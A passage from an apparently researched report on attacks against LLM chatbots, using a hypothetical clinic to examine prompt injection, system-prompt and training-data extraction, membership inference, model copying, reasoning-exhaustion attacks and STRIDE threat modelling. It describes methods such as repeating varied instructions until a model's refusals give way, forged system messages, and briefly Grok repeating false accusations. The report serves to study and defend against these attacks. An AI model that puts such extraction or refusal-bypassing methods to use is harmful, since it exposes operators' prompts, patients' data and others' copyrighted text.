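In all these cases, the only people known to have taken data were researchers, usually attacking their own accounts. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone else used CoSnitch, and Cato knows of no customers affected by ReLeak. Assodigitale's *Grok può esfiltrare dati personali tramite istruzioni cifrate nascoste nel web* (2026) found no public record of real attacks with the Grok technique.

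News coverage often blurs the distinction between researchers' demonstrations and attacks on real victims. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) is about SearchLeak, in which the "attackers" were researchers at Varonis. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, describes the same demonstration as "directly causing harm". Anyone counting attacks on real victims from the database's entries would therefore include it.

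People have already misused some deployed chatbots. Kaya and colleagues believe that the most popular plugin banned coding in its default prompts because customers had complained that visitors were using their chatbots to write code. In August 2026, people on the social network X put abusive claims about Elon Musk in their profiles and got Grok to repeat them in public. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*, the posts soon disappeared and some of the accounts were banned, but xAI made no formal statement.

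The "glitch" explanation in that headline came from Grok itself, which makes it weak evidence because a chatbot can't reliably report why it produced a reply. The users had asked Grok to repeat the profiles, much as people reportedly told Tay to repeat their phrases. Grok therefore seems to have done what its users asked, and it isn't clear that the profiles contained any instructions.

Neither example involves theft, but this is only weak evidence that thieves aren't using prompt injection, because the owner may see no trace of a successful theft. When Kaya and colleagues tested the eight plugins whose histories can be forged, none showed the forged messages in the owner's control panel. Criminals also have no reason to announce a method that works, whereas a security company gains publicity and perhaps customers by doing so.

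Researchers also choose which products to test. Kaya and colleagues ran their live tests on the most popular plugin partly because its developer pays outsiders to report flaws. Companies that do this are more likely to fix the flaws researchers find. Microsoft fixed all four Copilot flaws in the table, while only one of the eight plugin developers fixed the forged-history flaw. A clinic that judged the risk from news about Copilot would overestimate how quickly its own plugin's developer would respond.

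Researchers also usually wait for a fix before they publish, so the public learns of most flaws only after they have been fixed. The flaw in Grok became public while still unfixed because xAI had stopped responding. Other findings never reach the company. Adversa AI had used a related technique to make Google's Gemini produce forbidden content but, according to Xakep, didn't tell Google, whose reward programme doesn't cover jailbreaks. By August the technique worked much less often on Gemini, and the researchers don't know why.

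## Can a chatbot be made to leak its contents or exhaust its resources?

Even without causing a wrong booking or taking over a tool, an attacker may get the clinic's chatbot to reveal its system prompt, passages from its training data, or whether that data included a particular patient's record. An attacker can also use the replies to train a copy of the model. Other attackers only want to make the replies expensive to produce, whatever they contain.

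### System prompts

To get a system prompt, an attacker asks the model to repeat it, either openly or in disguise, for instance as a translation task.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, used a programming agent to extract models' instructions. The agent had 28 tactics and up to 20 attempts per model, and it favoured tactics that had already worked on the same model. The researchers report success on all 41 commercial models they tried, after an average of 2.8 turns. With 33 of the models, one request to describe their instructions was enough.

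But success here meant only that a model gave similar answers to different requests. The study graded 2% of the extracted prompts as verbatim and 29% as containing detailed rules. The other 68% gave little more than a name and general principles, which a model could produce from its training alone. Consistent answers can also be wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one.

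An attacker therefore needs more than repeated answers to confirm that an extracted prompt is real. Zheng and colleagues compared their extracted version of Grok's prompt with the one xAI had published and found a similarity of 0.89 out of 1. If no prompt has been published, the attacker can give the extracted one to another copy of the model and see whether that copy behaves like the original.

The clinic can test for leaks more easily, because it can plant a canary, a random string that serves no other purpose, in its own prompt. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests for leaks of private examples placed in a model's input, uses strings of 64 random hexadecimal digits. A model has practically no chance of guessing such a string, so a reply that contains it proves a leak.

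Counting shared words is a poor test of whether an attacker has recovered a chatbot's system prompt. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt that tells an agent to read a user's calendar. A false version that told the agent to refuse scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a short version with the right task scored 27. Li and colleagues also found that an older extraction method recovered less as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and even less when users saw only the final answer. Their own method, which reconstructs a prompt section by section, did better.

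Telling the model to keep its prompt secret helps little. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four models with known prompts. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the average similarity between the extracted and real versions from 0.719 to 0.676, although similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A long description of the attack tactics reduced the average to 0.587. It is hard to tell how much of the prompt is leaked at a score of 0.587, because two unrelated system prompts would also resemble each other to some extent.

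The clinic should therefore write its prompt as if patients will read it. If the prompt contains a database password, one leak exposes the database. If it says that anyone who gives a certain staff code may see test results, a leak reveals the code. Passwords and permission checks belong in the server's code, which is never given to the model. Even without secrets, a leaked prompt can help an attacker by showing which excuses the chatbot accepts.

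### Text from the training data

Language models memorise some of the text they learn from. To extract it, an attacker supplies the beginning of a passage and asks the model to continue. If the reply matches a long stretch of the original, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried this with 13 books on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied only a book's opening words, then repeatedly asked for more. Two models refused at first, so the researchers sent random variations of the instruction, with changed capitals, shuffled words and look-alike characters, until one worked. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words.

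| Model | Share of the book recovered | Variations tried before one worked | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none needed | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none needed | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. Newer models have replaced all four. Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after the models' training ended, and none of the models could continue its opening.

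A famous novel appears on the web many times, whereas a patient's message to the clinic may appear in the training data once. The clinic can measure its own risk by adding canaries to the data before fine-tuning a model. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a score for this test, called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

The rank is the secret's position when the model orders all possible secrets from most to least likely. If the clinic plants one of a million possible patient numbers and the model ranks it first, the exposure is at its maximum, about 20. If the model has learned nothing about the number, the rank will probably be near the middle and the exposure about 1.

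*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that canaries seen very late in training can leave a stronger trace than those seen earlier and far more often. It also warns that results for canaries may not carry over to real records.

Even an intent classifier, which returns only labels, can leak text from its training data. *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* (2022) recovered the last one to three tokens of canaries, which are phrases planted in the training data to test for leaks, from a model that sorted Reddit posts by forum. The canaries were repeated in the training data, so this is weak evidence that a message appearing only once could be recovered.

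### Whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. If a fertility clinic trained its chatbot on patients' messages, confirming that a message was in the training data would reveal that its writer was a patient.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the strongest known methods. It works in three steps:

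1. Train many reference models similar to the target, each on a random half of a large collection of texts, so that about half of the models have seen any given text.
2. Measure how well each reference model predicts the text in question. Models that have seen it usually predict it slightly better.
3. Measure the target's prediction and see which group it resembles more.

The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models and used 128 in each of the main attacks. They measured an attack's success by the chance that it scores a text from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing would give 0.5. With normal training, the result never reached 0.7, and it was only 0.553 for the largest model, which had about a billion parameters. Training a smaller model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised its result from 0.620 to 0.744.

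This achieves little for the resources it takes, and an attacker at the clinic's chat window couldn't take the third measurement, because the chatbot doesn't show the model's probabilities. But the clinic's own data may be at more risk than web text. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that membership inference works on data used for fine-tuning or placed in the prompt, but has had little success with pretraining data. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could detect a text and how easily they could extract it, so the clinic would need to test for both.

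### Copies of the model

An attacker can copy a model's behaviour by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. *DistillGuard* (2026) points out that this requires only standard fine-tuning tools and no knowledge of how the original was built. Early methods needed millions of queries, according to *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025), but newer ones use more informative questions and need far fewer.

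Collecting a chatbot's answers can be cheap. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, 20,000 answers of 300 tokens each would cost $60. If the attacker collected them through the clinic's free chat window, the clinic would pay.

A copy may also lack the original's safety training. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) copied a medical model using only harmless questions and answers, and reports that the copy's safety behaviour collapsed. This is probably because the harmless examples gave it few refusals to learn from. A copy also gives the attacker white-box access for practising other attacks.

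### Using the model for another task

Adversarial reprogramming makes a model do a job its owner never intended, without changing the model. Ye and Li describe a black-box version for text classifiers. Suppose an attacker wants to sort film reviews with the clinic's intent classifier. The attacker trains a program, by trial and reward, to turn each review into a sequence of words that the classifier labels "book" if the review is positive and "cancel" if it is negative. The attacker then reads "book" as "positive". The classifier isn't necessarily making a mistake, since the word sequences may have no correct label. As a defence, Ye and Li suggest increasing the number of queries an attacker needs to learn how the classifier responds.

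An attacker needs no such program to repurpose a language model. The visitors who got free code from shops' chatbots asked for it in ordinary language, and the code was more useful than the labels a reprogrammed classifier produces. Reprogramming a small classifier is now mostly of historical interest, because anyone who wants to sort film reviews can download a model that does it.

### Messages that make the chatbot slow and expensive

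Sponge examples are inputs designed to make a neural network do as much computation as possible. In text, unusual spellings can have this effect because they break into more tokens. Ye and Li describe a simpler attack, in which the attacker asks a chatbot for a very long story.

Reasoning models are more vulnerable to resource exhaustion because the message largely determines how long they reason before they reply. *OverThink* (2025) hid decoy problems in text that a model would read while answering another person's question. The model worked through them and still gave the expected answer, so the user would notice little except a delay. The attack increased the number of reasoning tokens by up to 46 times, and common defences such as filtering and paraphrasing were largely ineffective.

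In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short puzzles that cause long reasoning. They used a small network to predict the length of the target's reply almost instantly, because waiting for each full reply would have slowed training more and more as the puzzles improved. The table shows the average number of tokens that three commercial models from late 2025 produced, and the average for all ten models tested.

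| Model | Simple factual question | Competition maths problem | Attack puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| All ten models | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

On average, the puzzles produced 16 times as many tokens as simple questions but only 1.6 times as many as competition maths. An attacker could therefore do much of the damage by pasting in hard maths problems. Neither kind of message looks like an attack. When the researchers checked one model's inputs and early output for signs of abuse, they caught only 1.6% of the puzzles.

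Liu and colleagues estimate the cost of a message as

cost ≈ price per token × (input + reasoning + reply tokens)

The next table applies this to the clinic, with invented token counts and a single price of $10 per million tokens. The last column assumes the clinic limits reasoning and reply to a combined 4,000 tokens.

| | Ordinary message | Slowdown message | Slowdown message with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
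| Input, including the system prompt | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reasoning and reply | 500 | 19,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost | 1.5 cents | 20 cents | 5 cents |

A thousand ordinary messages a day cost the clinic $15. A hundred slowdown messages add $20, which more than doubles the bill. With the limit, they add $5.

The attack can also delay other users. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handled one request at a time, with one request in ten coming from an attacker. With a limit of 32,000 tokens per response, the attacker took up 64.3% of the computing time and the server completed ordinary requests at half the usual rate. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the attacker's share was 27.4%. The ordinary requests were all simple factual questions, so the attacker's share would be smaller on a server whose users ask harder questions.

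### Limits and what they cost honest users

An output cap is the most direct protection against slowdown attacks. Liu and colleagues warn that low caps also cut off legitimate reasoning and detailed answers, a serious drawback for a general assistant. A clinic's chatbot that mostly handles appointments would lose much less. But a cap does little to prevent the extraction of training text. Ahmed and colleagues limited Claude's replies to 250 tokens themselves when extracting text, because longer replies triggered refusals.

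Limits on the number of messages work best against attacks that need many. Under a limit of 50 messages a day, extracting the Harry Potter novel would have taken two days on Grok 3, four on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Such a limit wouldn't protect a system prompt that leaks in three messages, and attackers can spread their queries over several accounts. A limit could also block a carer who books for several relatives, or a patient who has to keep rephrasing a request that the chatbot misreads.

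Logging can reveal someone who is copying the model. Each question may look normal, but *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that weak signs add up over many requests. *Caliber* (2026) cautions that honest heavy users can resemble attackers in the number and kinds of queries they send, so the clinic might suspend some of them by mistake. The logs would also contain patients' questions about their health, and anyone who stole the logs would get more private information than most of these attacks could extract from the model.

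## Which threat category does each attack belong to?

A clinic can't defend its chatbot against every attack at once, so it has to list what could go wrong and decide what to fix first. Security engineers call this threat modelling and prefer to do it before the system is built. STRIDE, one of the best-known methods, sorts threats into six categories. According to *Less is more*, Microsoft, the car industry and agile software teams use it.

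An attack's category affects which defences people look for. Engineers who classify it as tampering will look for ways to detect altered data, whereas those who classify it as elevation of privilege will look at permissions. Published mappings disagree about where prompt injection belongs, and some have no category for reworded messages.

### Six threats and the properties they violate

*A Generalized Threat Model for Visual Sensor Networks* credits STRIDE to Kohnfelder and Garg, and *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls* dates its development at Microsoft to 1999. Each STRIDE threat is the opposite of a property that a secure system should have.

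| Category | What happens | Property lost | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone or something passes for another person or program | Authenticity | A stranger logs in as a patient |
| Tampering | Someone modifies legitimate data or code | Integrity | An intruder changes dates in the appointment database |
| Repudiation | Someone denies an action, and nobody can prove they did it | Non-repudiation | A patient denies cancelling, and the clinic has no log |
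| Information disclosure | Data reaches someone who has no right to it | Confidentiality | A patient sees another patient's test results |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users can't use the system | Availability | A flood of messages blocks the booking service |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone does more than their permissions allow | Authorisation | A patient cancels other people's appointments |

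All six examples could happen on a booking website with no chatbot. The understanding layer makes attacks harder to categorize because an attacker can use it to cause harm without stealing a password or altering a file.

STRIDE also assumes an attacker. If a patient's own typing error makes the classifier cancel the wrong appointment, no category applies, although the harm is the same. Microsoft's approach to machine learning builds on STRIDE but also covers accidents. According to *STRIDE AI An Approach to Identifying Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning Assets*, it divides failures into intentional and unintentional ones.

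### The clinic's data flows and trust boundaries

A STRIDE analysis usually starts with a data flow diagram, which shows the people and outside systems that use the software, the processes that handle data, the places that store it, and how data moves between them.

At the clinic, a patient's message goes to the application, which checks the login and passes the message to the language model. The model can use one tool to read and change appointments, another to look up test results, and a third to fetch passages from stored documents such as referral letters. The application also keeps a log. The model came from an outside supplier, and the clinic fine-tuned it on messages that a contractor had labelled.

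Data crosses a trust boundary at four points:

- **Patient to application.** The clinic has no control over what a patient types or what the patient's browser sends. Replies cross the same boundary in the other direction.
- **Outside content to model.** A referral letter may contain text that its author wrote for the model.
- **Model to tools.** An attacker may have influenced the model's request, so a tool that obeys it without checks is trusting the attacker.
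- **Supplier to clinic.** Model files and training examples arrive from people the clinic can't supervise.

In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025), Nagaraja and Bahsi drew a much more detailed diagram of a medical assistant, with five outside entities, seven processes, four data stores, 33 data flows and eight trust boundaries. One boundary surrounds the language model because they treat everything that enters or leaves it as untrusted.

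They also had to decide what kind of element the model was, because analysts usually consider only some threat categories for each kind. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) shows the standard scheme.

| Element of the diagram | Categories to consider |
|---|---|
| Outside person or system | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Process | All six |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
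| Data store | Tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service |

Nagaraja and Bahsi drew the language model as a process, mainly because it acts on its inputs. An analyst could also reasonably draw it as a data store, since it is a large file of numbers, but would then never ask whether someone could impersonate a component that sends it prompts, or whether the model could gain access it shouldn't have.

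### A category for every attack class

The next table applies STRIDE to the attacks on the clinic's chatbot and its voice app. Several of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Attack | Boundary crossed | Property lost | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording that causes a wrong intent, slot or dialogue state | Patient to application | Integrity of the interpretation | Tampering, if any |
| Confusable app name or fake hand-over | Voice assistant to outside app | Authenticity | Spoofing |
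| Adversarial audio | Patient to application | Integrity, authenticity | Tampering, and spoofing if the command passes for the user's own |
| Poisoned training data or a backdoor | Supplier to clinic | Integrity | Tampering |
| Altered model under a trusted name | Supplier to clinic | Authenticity, integrity | Spoofing, tampering |
| Forged conversation history | Patient to application | Authenticity, integrity | Spoofing, tampering |
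| Direct prompt injection | Patient to application | Authorisation | Elevation of privilege, and spoofing if the text claims another role |
| Indirect prompt injection | Outside content to model, then model to tools | Integrity, authorisation | Tampering, elevation of privilege |
| Jailbreak | Patient to application | Authorisation | Elevation of privilege |
| Extraction of the system prompt or training text | Application to patient | Confidentiality | Information disclosure |
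| Membership inference | Application to patient | Confidentiality | Information disclosure |
| Copying the model | Application to patient | Confidentiality | Information disclosure |
| Using the model for another task | Patient to application | Authorisation | Elevation of privilege |
| Messages that cause long reasoning | Patient to application | Availability | Denial of service |

Repudiation doesn't appear, because it depends on the records that remain after an attack. For example, the plugins that Kaya and colleagues tested didn't show forged messages to the website's owner, so the owner couldn't prove what a visitor had sent.

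### How one attack spans several categories

Suppose the clinic uses one of the plugins that accept forged system messages. A logged-in patient forges a message from the clinic saying that this user is a member of staff. The patient then asks for somebody else's test results and cancels all of Dr Shah's appointments for Tuesday.

The forged message is spoofing, because it appears to come from the developer. The release of the test results is information disclosure. The cancellations are elevation of privilege, because a patient has no right to make them. They are also tampering, because they alter the appointment records, and denial of service to other patients. If the log omits the forged message, the attacker can deny having sent it, which is repudiation, and the conversation then covers all six categories.

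STRIDE's categories describe effects, so it is not a fault that one attack can belong to several. Separating the effects is useful because the clinic may be able to stop one without stopping the others. For instance, a login check in the results tool would prevent the disclosure but not the spoofing.

Counting threats by category is risky because the categories overlap. An analyst who stops at the forged message records one case of spoofing, while one who follows the same attack to its end records six threats. Their totals will support different priorities.

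### Is a misleading message tampering?

A patient with a valid account writes "Please drop my booking with Dr Shah on Tuesday", and the classifier books a second appointment. The patient used the ordinary chat window, and the clinic received exactly the words the patient sent. If the patient chose this wording to cause the error, the message is an adversarial example, but it isn't clear that it is tampering.

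*Taxonomy of AISecOps Threat Modeling for Cloud Based Medical Chatbots* (Annette, Banu and colleagues, 2023) defines tampering as deliberately altering or destroying data "through unauthorized channels". *A Generalized Threat Model for Visual Sensor Networks* defines it as modifying legitimate data or code. Neither definition fits this case, because the clinic authorised the channel and the patient didn't modify any existing data or code.

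The argument for classifying the attack as tampering is that the chatbot's record of what the patient wants has lost its integrity, because the chatbot's later steps rely on the classifier's wrong output. Annette and colleagues seem to accept this reasoning for SQL injection, which they classify as tampering even though an attacker can carry it out through a form that anyone may use.

SQL injection can change records that the attacker has no right to change, but a patient who confuses the classifier about their own booking gains nothing, because they could have made the second booking by asking for it. If the same trick cancels a stranger's appointment, the attacker has tampered with a record and exceeded their permissions. The threat category therefore describes the changed record more accurately than the message that caused the change.

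Labelling a misleading message from a permitted user as "tampering" might also lead an engineer to choose a defence that can't work. A digital signature, a usual protection against tampering, can show whether a message changed on its way to the clinic, but this message would always pass that check.

Indirect prompt injection raises the same problem. An attacker who edits a genuine referral letter is plainly tampering. But if the attacker is a doctor who writes their own letter and sends it in the normal way, the model's task changes even though nobody has altered any data.

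*ADMIn* (2024) avoids the dispute by sorting attacks by whether they target the dataset, the model or the input. The misleading booking request is then an attack on the input, whatever harm it causes. This makes classification easier, but the label doesn't show what the clinic could lose, which STRIDE was designed to show.

### Four mappings that disagree

Annette and colleagues applied STRIDE to medical chatbots, using the four modules that Ye and Li had proposed. The security company Sophos applied it to AI systems in general in an undated article, written while the security organisation OWASP was drafting its first list of risks for language models. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) gives each category a new meaning for AI. Its framework is separate from the older one of almost the same name. The next table compares these mappings with Nagaraja and Bahsi's 2025 healthcare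 model.

| Attack | Annette and colleagues | Sophos | Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | Nagaraja and Bahsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Not discussed | Spoofing, tampering | Elevation of privilege | Tampering |
| Jailbreak | Not discussed | Part of prompt injection | Elevation of privilege | Tampering |
| Adversarial examples | Tampering (voice only) | Tampering, information disclosure | Not in the mapping | No worked example |
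| Poisoned training data | Not discussed | Tampering | Tampering | Outside the study |
| Replaced or fake model | Repudiation | Spoofing | Spoofing | Spoofing |
| Overloading the system | Denial of service | Denial of service | Denial of service | Denial of service |

The four agree about denial of service, where the harm is easy to recognise. They disagree most about prompt injection and jailbreaks.

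Annette and colleagues' most surprising choice is to classify model replacement as repudiation. Swapping the clinic's language model for one with a backdoor changes the code that the clinic runs, which is tampering. It may also be spoofing if the new model carries the old one's name. It would be repudiation if the clinic couldn't later show which model gave a particular answer, which might happen, but Annette and colleagues don't make this argument. They also classify fake goodbyes from voice apps as repudiation, although these work by deceiving the user about what is running.

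Their discussion covers adversarial voice but never mentions adversarial text. This looks like an oversight, because the two papers they cite on white-box and black-box attacks are about text. A clinic that used their taxonomy as a checklist would test its speech recogniser but might never test its intent classifier.

More generally, dividing the chatbot into components and dealing with the threats to each, as they propose, is not enough to justify their conclusion that "we may claim that it is secure". An indirect prompt injection can succeed even if every tool works correctly, because the failure comes from combining the tools with a model that obeys the planted text.

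Sophos's article classifies prompt injection as spoofing and tampering in its table, but as spoofing and information disclosure in its text. All three labels are defensible, because Sophos uses "prompt injection" for a wide group of attacks, including jailbreaks and the extraction of system prompts, that no single category could cover.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz took the opposite approach and gave each category one main AI threat. Tampering means poisoning the data or the model, and elevation of privilege means "alignment bypass", which is getting around a model's safety rules. This tidy scheme has no place for a reworded message that a classifier mislabels, or for attacks on the clinic's own rules, such as its cancellation fee, which the provider's safety training doesn't cover.

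Nagaraja and Bahsi recorded direct prompt injection twice, once in the data flow from the user to the web application and once in the language model. They classified it as tampering both times. For the data flow, the standard scheme allowed only tampering, disclosure or denial of service, so that choice partly reflects how they drew the diagram. For the model, all six categories were available. Recording the attack in both places was useful because it showed that both the security team, which filters incoming messages, and the data scientists, who can train the model to reject bad prompts, need to defend against it.

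### Insurance chatbots

Bokolo and Daramola (2024) analysed a South African insurer's chatbots in *Elicitation of security threats and vulnerabilities in Insurance chatbots using STRIDE*. They concluded that most threats came from tampering, elevation of privilege and spoofing.

An earlier thesis by the same lead author shows how such an analysis can miss the understanding layer. *Data Security in Chatbots for the Insurance Industry* (Bokolo, 2023) covered five chatbots at a South African insurer, four for staff and one for customers on WhatsApp. Its tables list phishing, stolen equipment, weak passwords and badly configured servers, but no attack on language understanding. The closest entry is faulty input checking, listed as a coding error. This omission matters less than it would at the clinic, because the insurer's chatbots mainly looked up documents and answered common questions.

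The number of threats the thesis lists in each category doesn't measure how likely or harmful the attacks are. It depends on how finely the analyst divided each problem and how often they repeated it. The tampering table lists 14 possible threats, two of which are physical theft, while the denial of service table lists three. Insecure default settings appear in five of the six tables.

### Attack paths in healthcare

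Nagaraja and Bahsi divide threats to medical chatbots into three categories. Conventional threats, such as stolen passwords, target the ordinary software. Adversarial threats target the machine-learning model, for instance by copying it. Conversational threats, such as prompt injection, work through the text the language model reads. A list of these threats doesn't show how an attacker might combine them. A single attack can use all three, and an attacker may need a stolen password before they can send the injection.

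Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, therefore start from three attacker goals: interfering with medical treatment, leaking health records and disrupting access. They draw an attack–defence tree for each, with the goal at the top, the steps that lead to it branching out below, and each defence beside the step it makes harder.

They score each step with part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws:

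exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × interaction

Each of the last four terms is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the attack gets harder. Take an attacker who has an ordinary patient account, works over the internet and needs no help from anyone else. With the standard CVSS values, the score for a simple attack is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.8

If the attack needs unusual conditions, the value for complexity falls from 0.77 to 0.44, and the score falls to about 1.6.

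The scores are then combined. If the attacker can choose between routes, the highest score counts, because the attacker will take the easiest one. If the attacker must complete several steps, the lowest score counts, because the hardest step limits the whole attack. For example, an attacker who must gain access to the chat before injecting a prompt could log in as a patient. If the login and the injection each score 2.8, the path scores 2.8.

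One of the rules can lower the calculated risk when the attacker gains another way in. A majority vote among the ways of gaining access determines the injection's complexity, and a tie counts as high complexity. If the attacker can intercept another patient's connection as well as log in, the vote is tied, because interception is complex. Logging in is still the easiest route, with a score of 2.8 against 1.6 for interception, but the tie lowers the scores of both the injection and the path to 1.6. For a leak of confidential records, the final CVSS score would fall from 6.5 to 5.3 out of 10.

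Nagaraja and Bahsi call the rule for ties conservative. In a risk assessment, the cautious choice would be the one that gives the higher risk.

CVSS also has no metric for how often a model follows an injected instruction, and Ye and colleagues found that this rate depends heavily on the surrounding text. An analyst could rate the versions that succeed less often as more complex, but CVSS allows only two values for complexity. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge earlier findings that CVSS distinguishes poorly between individual attacks on language models, and they hope that scoring whole attack paths will help.

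The trees also include defences, but their effects are assumed. For example, a second login check is assumed to raise the privileges an attacker needs from low to high. The calculation then shows how much the score would fall if the defence worked as assumed, not whether it works. The trees are more useful for finding steps that many attacks share. They also include a malicious authorised user as one way to reach the prompt, which is easy to forget because the insurance thesis emphasises intruders.

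### What NIST, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP classify

STRIDE is one of several schemes that a clinic might come across. They sort different things, so they aren't direct alternatives. Others include the NIST classification and ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against machine learning, published by the US research organisation MITRE. MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, covers conventional computer systems. OWASP lists ten major risks in applications built on language models.

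The next table shows how each scheme classifies an attack in which someone plants an instruction in a referral letter to make the clinic's chatbot cancel a patient's appointments.

| Scheme | What it sorts | How it describes the planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Effects on a system's security | Tampering with what the model reads, then elevation of privilege |
| NIST | Attacks, by timing, goal, capability and knowledge | An attack during use by someone who controls outside content |
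| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques | Prompt injection |
| OWASP list for language models | Risks in an application | Prompt injection, and excessive agency if the chatbot can cancel without a check |

Excessive agency means that developers have given a model more power than it needs. This is a design weakness that exists even if nobody attacks. In 2025, Nagaraja and Bahsi matched an earlier OWASP list with ATLAS and found equivalents for seven of the ten risks. The other three were excessive agency, careless handling of the model's output and overreliance on its answers. All three describe what developers or users do rather than what attackers do, which helps explain why they had no equivalent.

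Not every scheme covers a reworded message that fools an intent classifier. NIST would call it evasion, and ATLAS has a technique named "Craft Adversarial Data", but the OWASP list that Nagaraja and Bahsi used has no entry for it. As *ADMIn* notes, OWASP published a separate list for machine learning in 2023, so a clinic that runs a classical chatbot should not rely only on the list for language models.

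OWASP's numbering can also mislead. LLM06 means sensitive information disclosure in the list from the 2025 healthcare study, but excessive agency in the version that Nagaraja and colleagues used for their April 2026 robot study. A security report that gives only the number could lead the clinic to fix the wrong problem.

### Does threat modelling make a chatbot safer?

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz offer the most direct evidence. They applied their framework to a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. The chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024. They report that the attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%.

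The analysts' framework covers mapping the system, listing threats, testing attacks and recommending fixes. While mapping the system, they found that emails from strangers reached the model's context window. They wrote 50 attack prompts, ten for each of five kinds of attack, and ran each prompt three times. An attack succeeded if the chatbot left its assigned subject, revealed its system prompt or produced forbidden content. Afterwards, they removed formatting code from retrieved documents and put labels around each email to mark it as outside text.

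| Kind of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% |
| Payload splitting | 90% | 20% |
| Context manipulation | 80% | 15% |
| Gradual role play | 85% | 20% |
| Injection through documents | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

Some of these percentages can't be exact because they don't correspond to whole numbers of trials. Each kind of attack had 30 trials, and 85% of 30 is 25.5. The same problem affects 75% and 15% of 30, and 15% of all 150 trials. Rounding to the nearest five percentage points would explain this, but the paper doesn't mention rounding. Neither rounding nor chance could explain a drop this large.

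The drop in the success rate of direct jailbreaks, from 70% to 10%, is harder to explain. Both fixes, as the paper describes them, apply to retrieved documents, but in a direct jailbreak the user types the attack into the chat, so there is no obvious reason why labels around emails would help. The new system prompt may have contained other changes that the paper doesn't mention.

The study also has no comparison group. Labelling outside text is a well-known precaution that a developer could have added quickly without knowing about STRIDE-AI. The experiment therefore measures how the fixes affected one small model, but provides little evidence about whether the framework helped anyone find them. The paper reports no adaptive attack either, such as an email written by someone who knows about the labels to make the labelled section appear to end early.

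Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz say that the framework correctly predicted indirect prompt injection as a critical risk. Researchers had demonstrated that attack in 2023, and in this test injection through documents had the second-lowest success rate of the five. In the paper's main example, an email contains a passage that imitates a system message. The chatbot replied that it had made the sender an administrator, and it printed a list of passwords. The paper describes no tools or user database connected to the chatbot, so the model may have invented both the change and the passwords, in which case the reply was wrong but nobody's privileges had changed.

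The framework's risk score is likelihood times impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The analysts scored the injection at 4 × 5 = 20, or "critical", before the fixes and 2 × 5 = 10, or "medium", afterwards. But the likelihood scale depends on the tools and expertise an attacker needs, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz don't explain how a lower success rate reduces likelihood from 4 to 2. They acknowledge that different analysts might give different scores.

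In the insurance thesis, Bokolo measured whether people liked a threat model, not whether it prevents attacks. Three security experts and two chatbot developers, all from the same company, completed a standard usability questionnaire. The average score was 79.4 out of 100, which counts as good. One participant's total for the five odd-numbered questions was 30, although the maximum is 25. Correcting it would lower the average to 77 at most, which is still good.

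A better test would be to give the same chatbot to two groups of engineers, one using STRIDE and the other using only their usual checklist. Outside attackers who knew about the fixes would then try to break both versions. The difference in the attackers' success rates between the two versions would measure what the threat modelling added, which neither the STRIDE-AI case study nor the insurance questionnaire can do.

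## Which defences hold against an attacker who adapts?

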